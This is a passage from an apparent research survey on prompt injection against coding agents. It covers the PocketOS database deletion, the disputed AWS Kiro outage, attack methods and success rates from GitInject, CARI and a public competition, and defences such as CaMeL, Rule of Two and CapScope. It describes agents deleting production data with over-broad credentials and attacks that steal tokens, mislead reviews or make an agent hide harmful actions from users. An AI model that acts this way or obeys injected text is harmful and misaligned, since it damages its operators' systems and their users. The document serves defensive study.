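PocketOS had created this token to add and remove domains, but it also carried blanket authority over Railway's API, including the power to delete volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed this. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) calls it a root API token, while other reports describe it as a token for managing web domains, and both descriptions fit.

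The Verge also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own explanation afterwards. A model's explanation of its actions isn't reliable evidence of what caused them. The agent's permissions are better established, since the deletion could not have happened without them. Crane says Railway's API required no confirmation and did not restrict the token to the test environment.

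Particle News' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS first relied on a three-month-old backup, and that Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies. In the meantime, missing reservations and new customer records disrupted weekend operations for PocketOS's customers.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the system, a cost calculator for customers, was down for 13 hours after Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This account comes from unnamed employees. Amazon describes the event as extremely limited, affecting a single service in parts of mainland China.

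Amazon also disputes the cause, blaming user error. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but had its operator's permissions, which were too broad because of a human mistake. Although Amazon disputes that the agent made a bad decision, the outage still shows how much those permissions allowed. Amazon argues that a person could have caused the same outage with them. If so, an attacker who controlled the agent could have too.

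AWS made peer review mandatory afterwards, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon Q had contributed to an earlier outage, which Amazon says did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Such incidents are hard for outsiders to count, as a later dispute shows. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

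### What accidents reveal about attacks

In the expected-loss model, accidents are evidence about L, the loss from one successful attack. An attacker who controlled the PocketOS agent could have done at least as much damage with the same token, and probably more. The agent stopped after one deletion, but an attacker could have copied the customer data first and then looked for other systems the token could reach. The company recovered using Railway's off-site copies, which presumably survived because the token could not reach them.

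Accidents are weak evidence about p, the probability that an injected instruction succeeds. No outsider's text misled the agent at PocketOS, and nobody has suggested that any misled Kiro. A model might refuse a stranger's request to delete a database and still delete one while trying to repair a fault. Training against prompt injection may not prevent such mistakes, and a model that rarely makes them may still be easy to hijack. The accident rate can't be calculated from press reports either, because they cover disasters and nobody publishes the number of uneventful deployments.

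The PocketOS agent met an obstacle, searched for a credential and took a drastic shortcut. An attacker might be able to provoke the same behaviour by creating the obstacle, for example with a configuration that always fails in staging, without asking for a deletion. None of the studies above tested this. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would miss such an attack because it contains none, but a token that could only manage domains would prevent the deletion, as it would have in the PocketOS accident.

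## How often injected instructions succeed

Published attack success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to 100%. Part of that range reflects differences between models. Much of the rest comes from how researchers count successes, how many tries the attacker gets and how the instruction reaches the agent. A company that takes p, the chance that one injected instruction succeeds, from someone else's test therefore needs to know how the test worked.

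### One competition, several success rates

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues shows how much the definition of success matters. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, worked in a software repository in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots in the other 8, which were the only ones that involved images.

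Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers report the rate per attempt, which is the better choice because participants could hold back attacks that had visibly failed.

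In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in 23.7% of the cases where it took it, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For a pipeline agent, the rate of harmful actions matters more than the overall rate, because the attacker has a stolen token before anyone reads the final message.

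Success rates also differ when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35.1%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

| Setting | Attack success rate, all models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer use, through screenshots | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
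| Coding | 2.51% | Not given here | Not given here |

The two models were more vulnerable through screenshots than through text tools, but on average across all models, attacks succeeded more often through text tools. The tasks differed between settings, and three of the models could not take images, so these rates don't isolate the effect of an image. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding attacks succeeded least often because the scenarios used real coding transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

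More capable models were not clearly safer. Attacks tended to succeed less often on models that scored higher on a hard science test, but with so few models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The models are also about a year old. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

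A single-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The first few attempts thus behaved almost independently, but the success rate after more attempts was well below this prediction, as in the Opus 4.6 test described earlier.

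People who can invent new attacks don't seem to run into the same limit. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. When the researchers replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, but not always.

Attacks developed against a robust model were the most likely to work on other models. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The largest group of nearly identical attacks consisted of 63 with text saying that the agent was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Attacks from this group worked on nine models.

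Testing with fixed attack texts can also make a model look safer than it is. In the scanned-document test described earlier, ordinary written instructions never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but instructions tuned to its responses succeeded 47% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. The bound doesn't cover attackers who exchange several messages with the agent.

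### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

Most tests of agents use simulated tools. With GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues attacked agents in real GitHub workflows. For each run, their software created a temporary public repository, added the workflow and its secrets, and opened a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then started the agent as it would in any project. When the job finished, the software checked the outcome and deleted the repository.

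For most attacks, the researchers measured success by querying GitHub, for example to see whether a token had appeared in a comment. An injected instruction can't mislead this kind of check. Attacks on a reviewer's judgement succeeded if the review missed a flaw, so Gemini 3.1 Pro graded those reviews and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

The study tested eleven text-only attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, which left 23 combinations to test. In the table, a combination counts as successful if the attack worked on at least one model.

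| Attacker's goal | Example | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | The agent copies a repository token from the runner into a public comment | 5 of 10 |
| Mislead a review | The reviewer ignores a flaw because another team supposedly handles it | 5 of 6 |
| Discover private projects | The agent lists the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up costs | A very long pull request description keeps the model reading and writing | 4 of 4 |

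The first attack works because GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto the runner also saves the repository token in a settings file there, so anything that can read the file can read the token. The last attack needs no secrets. It cost the owner $1.11 per pull request when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused, because it still had to read the text.

### Pull request text and instruction files

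The place where the attacker put the instruction made a large difference. Leaving out the attacks on cost, these are the numbers of attacks that succeeded against each model in the main comparison:

| Model | In pull request or issue text | In an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
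| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every injected instruction in pull request and issue text. Seven of the nine followed both attacks in an instruction file, even though the file came from the same unmerged pull request that the agent was reviewing. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. They were the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested, but the newest Google model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed both attacks, so switching to a newer model isn't a dependable fix.

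The best evidence that it matters where an instruction is placed comes from an attack on Gemini's API key. The same instruction failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request description, and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. In a similar check, Claude was given a pull request that added a flawed security module. It reported the flaw when there was no instruction file, and missed it when CLAUDE.md marked that kind of code as out of scope.

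Rewording the attacks didn't change the outcome. The researchers had another model write ten versions of each of two attacks and tried each version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked when placed in an instruction file, and none worked when placed in the pull request description.

These results show what an agent does once it is running, not what an outsider could achieve. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to the trigger that gives secrets to outsiders' pull requests, but left the Claude and Codex review workflows on the trigger that withholds secrets from forks by default. In many projects, those two agents would therefore probably not have the key they need to run when an outsider opens a pull request.

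### What five runs can show

Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times on each model, and on GitHub every set of five had the same result: all successes or all failures. Five failures are still weak evidence by themselves. With no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval they use (the Wilson interval) is

**z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96**

For n = 5 failed attempts and no successes, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack with a true success rate that high would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 73 failures without a success, and lowering it to 1% would take 381. By the same calculation, five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

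The results as a whole are more informative than any single set of five. The detailed results cover 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model, and 31 of them never succeeded. If many of those had a true success rate of, say, 20%, about two thirds of them should have produced a mixture of successes and failures, but none did. So most of the 31 probably have true rates close to zero for these exact texts. One or two could still have much higher rates, and an attacker who rewrites the text after each failure might do better in any of the 31 combinations.

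### Why simulators missed most of the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues also ran attacks through three well-known simulators and compared their verdicts with live runs. Of the 69 cases compared, 14 succeeded on GitHub and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Real successes missed | Real failures reported as successes | Verdicts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
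| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the highest agreement because they predicted failure every time, and 79.7% of the attacks did fail. However, they detected none of the successful attacks. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most attacks fail.

The missed attacks depended on things that exist only on a real runner, such as a saved token. When a model followed the instruction to read the token, the simulated tool returned nothing, so the simulator recorded the attack as failed. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred because the simulator let data leave through a connection that the real sandbox blocks.

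Six of the ten tasks in the comparison were included because they used features of a live runner that none of the three simulators was built to reproduce, so the 71.4% isn't a general error rate for AgentDojo. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator with those features would miss fewer attacks.

Live tests can also be misleading if testers launch the attack from the wrong account. In one trial, an instruction in an error log made Claude move a release label to unreviewed code, which could have delivered that code to every user of the release. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub omits information that the workflow checks first.

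### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

To see whether the weakness was specific to GitHub, the researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on Hugging Face and on GitLab, another code-hosting service. With an instruction file, both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each of the three platforms.

Instructions injected through pull request text failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, they succeeded in stealing the token in five of five runs and in misleading the reviewer in one of five. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent gives a pull request description the same authority as an instruction file, but they didn't test this explanation. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product. The results do show that a model's resistance to pull request text on one platform may not carry over to another.

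### What the countermeasures cost

The researchers then tested seven defensive set-ups against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each set-up prevented.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the repository token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
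| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| First three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Adding one line to the workflow (`persist-credentials: false`) keeps the token from being saved, and doing so caused no problems in this test. This setting doesn't protect the model's API key, which is stored elsewhere. Restricting tools stopped the thefts that used shell commands but didn't keep reviews from being misled, because the agent can overlook a flaw without using any tools.

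For projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work, Isbarov and colleagues recommend using the first three defences together. Two attacks still got through: a pull request description that misled the reviewer, and the attack that runs up costs. Removing Markdown files also won't work for long as a defence, since some agents load instructions from other kinds of file and vendors keep adding more kinds.

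The trusted-author filter refuses to review outsiders' pull requests. It stopped every attack in the test, but only because they all came from outsiders. Adding the other three defences stopped no further attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by one, though they could still help if an attacker took over a trusted account.

The advisory set-up has some value, even though the table shows no benefit from it. The test counted a misled review as a successful attack even when the agent could no longer merge the code itself. In practice, a person would then have another chance to find the flaw. With only five ordinary tasks, each failed task lowers the utility score by 20 percentage points, so small differences in utility are weak evidence that one set-up is better than another.

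### The same words in an error message

Placement also matters outside pipelines. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied an attacker who controls a service that the agent has to use, such as another team's test server. When the agent calls the service during its normal work, the service returns an error message containing an instruction. The service can legitimately report its own faults, but it has no authority over the files on the developer's computer.

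The researchers gave agents exactly the same text in three places, all in the same simple harness:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The software delivered the text to the model in all three cases, so the differences can't come from the agent failing to open a file. A likely explanation is that an agent expects an error message to contain the next step and can't finish its task without dealing with the error.

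Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, and 2,845 of them (94.8%) succeeded. Success rates were lower in commercial products, at 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code. Both products resisted several attacks that named sensitive commands or files directly, but many of those attacks worked after the researchers reworded them as general diagnostic advice.

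These rates are far above the competition's 2.51% for coding, probably in large part because of the attacker's position. Someone who controls a live service can repeat the instruction after every failed step and adjust it to what the agent has just done. A compromised supplier could do this, but the customer who files a bug report with the online shop can't.

### What the vendors report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's tests as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

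| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several settings combined | 3.77% |
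| GPT-6 Sol | Several settings combined | 2.87% |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the models. Opus 4.8 has a higher coding rate than the older Opus 4.6, but this may only be because Anthropic tested it with a stronger attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3.77% in OpenAI's tests and 5.83% in the test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

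As in the competition, the risk depends heavily on what the success rate measures. Fable 5's attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios with at least one success, Fable 5 is far safer than the 56% figure implies.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which reach the model through material the agent reads, such as a stranger's bug report. Its higher figure of 99.99% is for a different threat, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the developer or of OpenAI.

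Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so its slightly lower rate fits the competition's finding that more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant.

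All these figures are for models released before November 2026, so they don't show how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 resists injection. Judging by the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable 5.2's card has its own section on prompt injection in agents. A company choosing a model should check that section for the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards before comparing percentages.

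### No live pipeline test with images

None of the vendor figures above separately measures instructions hidden in images. The figures for computer use through screenshots come closest, but the attack success rate for an agent clicking through a web page is a poor guide to what a coding agent would do with a screenshot in a bug report. VPI-Bench also tested agents that work from screenshots, but not in a pipeline.

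Every attack in GitInject and *CARI* was text, and no published study seems to have tested images in a live pipeline. Isbarov and colleagues have released their software, so another team could add a picture to one of the test pull requests. That team would need to record separately whether the workflow downloaded the picture, whether the model could read the words in it and whether the model followed them. If a pipeline never passes pictures to its model, the attack's success rate would be zero even if the model would have followed the instructions.

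Testing the picture both alone and with an instruction file that refers to it, as in Ghostcommit, would also be useful. GitInject's text results suggest that the combination would succeed more often, because most of the models that ignored instructions in a pull request description followed those in an instruction file.

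## Defences and what each one stops

An injected instruction does lasting damage only if the model reads and follows it, the agent has permission to carry it out, and nobody stops or reverses the result. A defender can block the attack at any of these points. Defences at the input lower p, the probability that an injected instruction succeeds. Limits on permissions and consequences mostly lower L, the loss when one succeeds, and work the same way whether the instruction arrived as text or in an image.

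### Controlling which images the model sees

The surest defence against instructions in images is to keep images away from the agent. An agent that reviews code rarely needs them, so the harness can drop attachments and refuse to open picture files. This also stops attacks that use pixel patterns without words. But the agent can no longer help with visual bugs such as the shop's grey photos. Replacing each picture with a written description restores some of that help, but the description can repeat the attacker's words.

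A project that needs images can check them during code review. Ghostcommit worked because reviewers skipped PNG files, and its discoverers' prototype scanner caught every image attack in a test on new pull requests. However, such a scanner only checks images in pull requests, so it misses those that reach the agent without code review, such as a screenshot in a bug report or a photo on a web page.

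Re-encoding an image, by resizing it or saving it in another format, takes little computation and may spoil an attack that depends on exact pixel values. It does much less against legible words. In the scanned-document test, tuned instructions often survived low-quality JPEG compression. It is more useful to shrink the image first and give that same version to the scanner, the user and the model, because anyone who checks it can then see words that appear only after shrinking.

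### Marking and detecting suspicious text

A harness can mark outside content so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Maloyan and Namiot describe Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, which puts delimiters around the content, encodes it or inserts marks throughout it. Marking adds little overhead, but it works only if the model takes the marks into account, and an attacker can imitate them, as the fake system messages in the README tests showed.

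A detector is a separate model or program that examines content before the agent reads it. Detectors stop most known attacks but do badly against attackers who adapt. Maloyan and Namiot collected other researchers' results for six detectors. In the original reports, each detector let through fewer than 12% of attacks, but when attackers adjusted their texts to the detector, 78% to 93% got through. These figures are second-hand, but the gap is so large that a company shouldn't rely on a detector's advertised detection rate.

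Some tools remove the suspicious part of an input and keep the rest. *CodeSentinel* (2026) does this for source code, but it cleans one piece of context at a time and doesn't fully handle an attack spread over many files. A detector is still worth running where its mistakes do little harm. The one in Claude Code only adds a warning to the agent's input, so a false alarm doesn't block any work.

### Render Before Reading: turning text into images

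*Render Before Reading*, from September 2026, proposes a defence called Pictionary, which renders all untrusted text as black letters on a white page and gives the model the image. The user's request and the standing instructions remain text. The model can still read the untrusted text but is less likely to follow instructions in it.

To test the idea, the researchers gave six models two incompatible instructions, such as replying "HELLO" and replying "GOODBYE", one as text and the other as an image. When given only one instruction, the models followed it almost every time, whether it was text or an image. When the two conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 followed the text 300 times as often as the image.

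This is probably because vendors teach models to follow instructions mostly with text. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The defence may therefore weaken as vendors train models to work from screenshots.

The strongest test combined two automated attackers with seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on it. The tasks came from the banking part of the AgentDojo simulator. The researchers tried every attack on each model as text and as an image, and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked.

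| Model | Cases compromised, text | Cases compromised, rendered as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering helped most with models that readily obey instructions in text but not in images. It made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each of the two strongest models improved on only one of the 42 cases that the human experts attacked, which could easily be chance.

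Rendering also did better than three existing filters in a separate test with three attack texts. Against GPT-5.4 mini, attacks succeeded in 82.1% of cases with no defence, 32.1% with the best filter and 3.6% with rendering. The researchers didn't tune those texts against each defence, so the gap might be smaller against an attacker who does.

For coding agents, the main drawback is lower accuracy. On 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with or without rendering, but rendering reduced GPT-5.4 mini's score from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%. An agent usually edits a file by quoting the exact text it wants to replace, so one misread character makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted text wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, though Haiku often recovered by trying again. The cost per bug rose by between 30% and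 55%.

A harness could avoid most of these errors by rendering only issues, comments and web pages, and leaving source code as text. But instructions hidden in code comments would then be as effective as they are without rendering. The researchers rendered every tool output, so they didn't measure this compromise.

Images can carry attacks, but rendering text as an image gives an attacker less control than accepting a picture from them. When the harness draws the page, the attacker chooses only the words. An attacker who supplies a picture also chooses the size, position and colour of the letters, and can add pixel patterns. Rendering weakens text attacks but, according to the paper, offers no protection against content that is already an image, so a project that adopts it still needs a separate defence for screenshots and diagrams. The project should also run any text filters before rendering,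 while there is still text to search.

### Separating the reader from the authority

All of the defences so far try to stop the model from obeying instructions in a stranger's text. Another approach is to assume that a model reading such text will sometimes obey it, and to give that model no power to act.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an email assistant, but a small repository task works too. Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to find out which page issue 52 is about and assign the issue to that page's owner. CaMeL would turn the request into a program like this:

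```
issue = read_issue(52)
page  = quarantined_model("Which page is this about?", issue, PageName)
owner = look_up_owner(page)
assign(issue=52, person=owner)
```

1. A privileged model writes the program from the developer's request. It never sees the issue.
2. An interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the issue and tags the text as coming from a stranger.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the issue. The interpreter accepts only a page name from it.
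4. The interpreter copies the tag to `page` and `owner`, because both values depend on the issue.
5. Before it assigns the issue, the interpreter checks the tagged values against the shop's rules. A rule might say that a stranger's text can influence which employee gets an issue but can never give anyone outside the team access. If a step breaks a rule, the interpreter refuses it or asks the developer.

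An instruction in the issue to publish a token has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. The customer can still cause a smaller problem by getting the quarantined model to give a wrong answer about the page, which sends the issue to the wrong employee.

The tags matter because an attacker can do harm without adding a step to the program. Willison's earlier design had both models but no tags. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that a malicious document could make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address, and the privileged model's program would send a confidential file to that address.

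Someone has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date, and users have to answer questions when a rule doesn't settle the matter. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that use prompts or filters. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security.

CaMeL also fits some coding tasks badly. A program written in advance works for assigning an issue, but an agent fixing a bug has to read the code before it can choose which file to edit. Partial versions may not help much. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate that kept CaMeL's main idea but checked only commands, and attack success barely changed. Progent, a system of rules for tool calls, cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models without a measurable gain in security. *INFUSE* didn't test the full CaMeL, which might have done better.

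*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that work from screenshots. The privileged model doesn't receive the screenshots, so it writes a plan with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined vision model then identifies what is on the screen, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

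An instruction in a screenshot can't add a step to this plan, but misleading content in the screenshot can still affect which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, the agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, which took it to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second vision model, makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

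Simpler forms of separation are easier to add to a repository tool. In the map-reduce pattern Willison describes, a separate sub-agent reads each file and can report only whether it is relevant. A hostile file can make that answer wrong but can't pass on an instruction. Coding agents usually need more than a yes or no. *Twin Agent* passes limited hints to the agent that edits the code. On part of SWE-bench, a warning about the hints and a simple detector each improved security, and using both gave the best balance between security and useful work.

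### Applying the Rule of Two to a repository

Meta's Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent only two of three risky properties, asks for less engineering than CaMeL. If the shop wants an agent to handle bug reports, it can remove any one of the three:

| Property removed | How the shop's agent would work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only issues written by employees | Someone has to rewrite customers' reports |
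| Sensitive access | It works on a copy of the public code with invented data and no secrets | It can't investigate faults in the live system |
| Changes and communication | It prepares a fix, which a person publishes | Every fix waits for a person |

An agent can also switch from one arrangement to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. This prevents the agent from sending data out, but it doesn't erase a malicious instruction the agent has already read, so the agent should also be unable to change anything important after the switch. Meta notes that the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

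### Narrow permissions for each agent

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, measured how much it helps to narrow a coding agent's permissions. Before their system, CapScope, opens any file, a separate model uses only the developer's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task needs. Ordinary software turns the prediction into a list of permissions and stores that list where no later text can change it.

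CapScope then divides the work among an agent that runs the tests, another that edits the code, a third that checks the result and an orchestrator that coordinates them. Each gets only the permissions for its own part. If a malicious test prints an instruction to replace a signing key, the agent that runs the tests may read it but can't edit source code.

The researchers planted the same kind of instruction in five places, including README files, instruction files and test output. All the attacks were text.

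| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| A separate list for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers, such as reading keys and deleting folders, while the attacks used ordinary project actions, such as writing to a source file. With CapScope, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, so the improvement came from the permissions, not from the model being more careful. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md.

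The test covered five small Python bugs and one fairly weak model, so the success rates may not apply to large projects, where predicting the necessary permissions would also be harder. In two of the failed repairs, CapScope had left out the permission to edit the faulty file. The extra time came partly from agents that kept retrying blocked actions, and a person watching could have stopped them.

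CapScope also can't stop an allowed command from running hostile code. A test command executes whatever is in the project's tests, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

### Secrets, sandboxes and network limits

An injected instruction can't make an agent leak a secret that the agent can't read. Developers can put fake values in the .env file on a development machine, which would have left the Ghostcommit attack with nothing useful to steal. They can also configure pipelines not to save the repository token on the runner, which stopped some of the attacks in GitInject.

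When an agent does need a credential, it should cover one job and expire when the job ends. The PocketOS deletion showed that scope matters as much as lifetime. The drawback is that teams must set up a role for each task and fix jobs that fail because a permission is missing.

The key for calling the model is harder to remove, because a pipeline agent can't work without it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in pipelines, handles this. The agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the runner, and sends its requests to a proxy in another container. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request. A third container holds the credentials for the agent's tools, so the agent can use both the model and the tools without having their keys.

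GitHub also lets the agent read the repository but only stage changes to it. After the agent stops, other software checks the changes against a list of permitted operations and a limit on quantity, such as three pull requests per run. This software also removes secrets and can strip links. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a further job looks for injection attempts and malicious code. A separate job with write permission then applies the changes that pass.

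This design blocks most of the routes by which pipeline agents have leaked keys, including the ones Novee used, but it can't guarantee that the code an agent proposes is sound. GitHub's description includes no attack success rates, so it is unclear how well the final checks work.

Sandboxes restrict the files and processes an agent can reach, and outbound network limits restrict where it can send data. Neither stops an agent from leaking data through a channel it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send out data in a plausible message. Data can leak through public GitHub comments in the same way. Strict network limits also interrupt work, because installing a new package fails until someone approves the site it comes from.

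Instruction files need their own protection. NVIDIA recommends restricting which configuration files an agent can write, alerting on unexpected changes to them, and pinning every dependency to an exact version. A review agent should also load its instructions from the main branch, not from the pull request under review. That would have stopped Codex from loading the override file that made it skip a vulnerable package.

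### Independent checks on actions

Checks on command text alone have failed. A better check covers what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a separate model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. Instructions in that content therefore can't reach the checker directly. The checker doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't use them to justify its actions.

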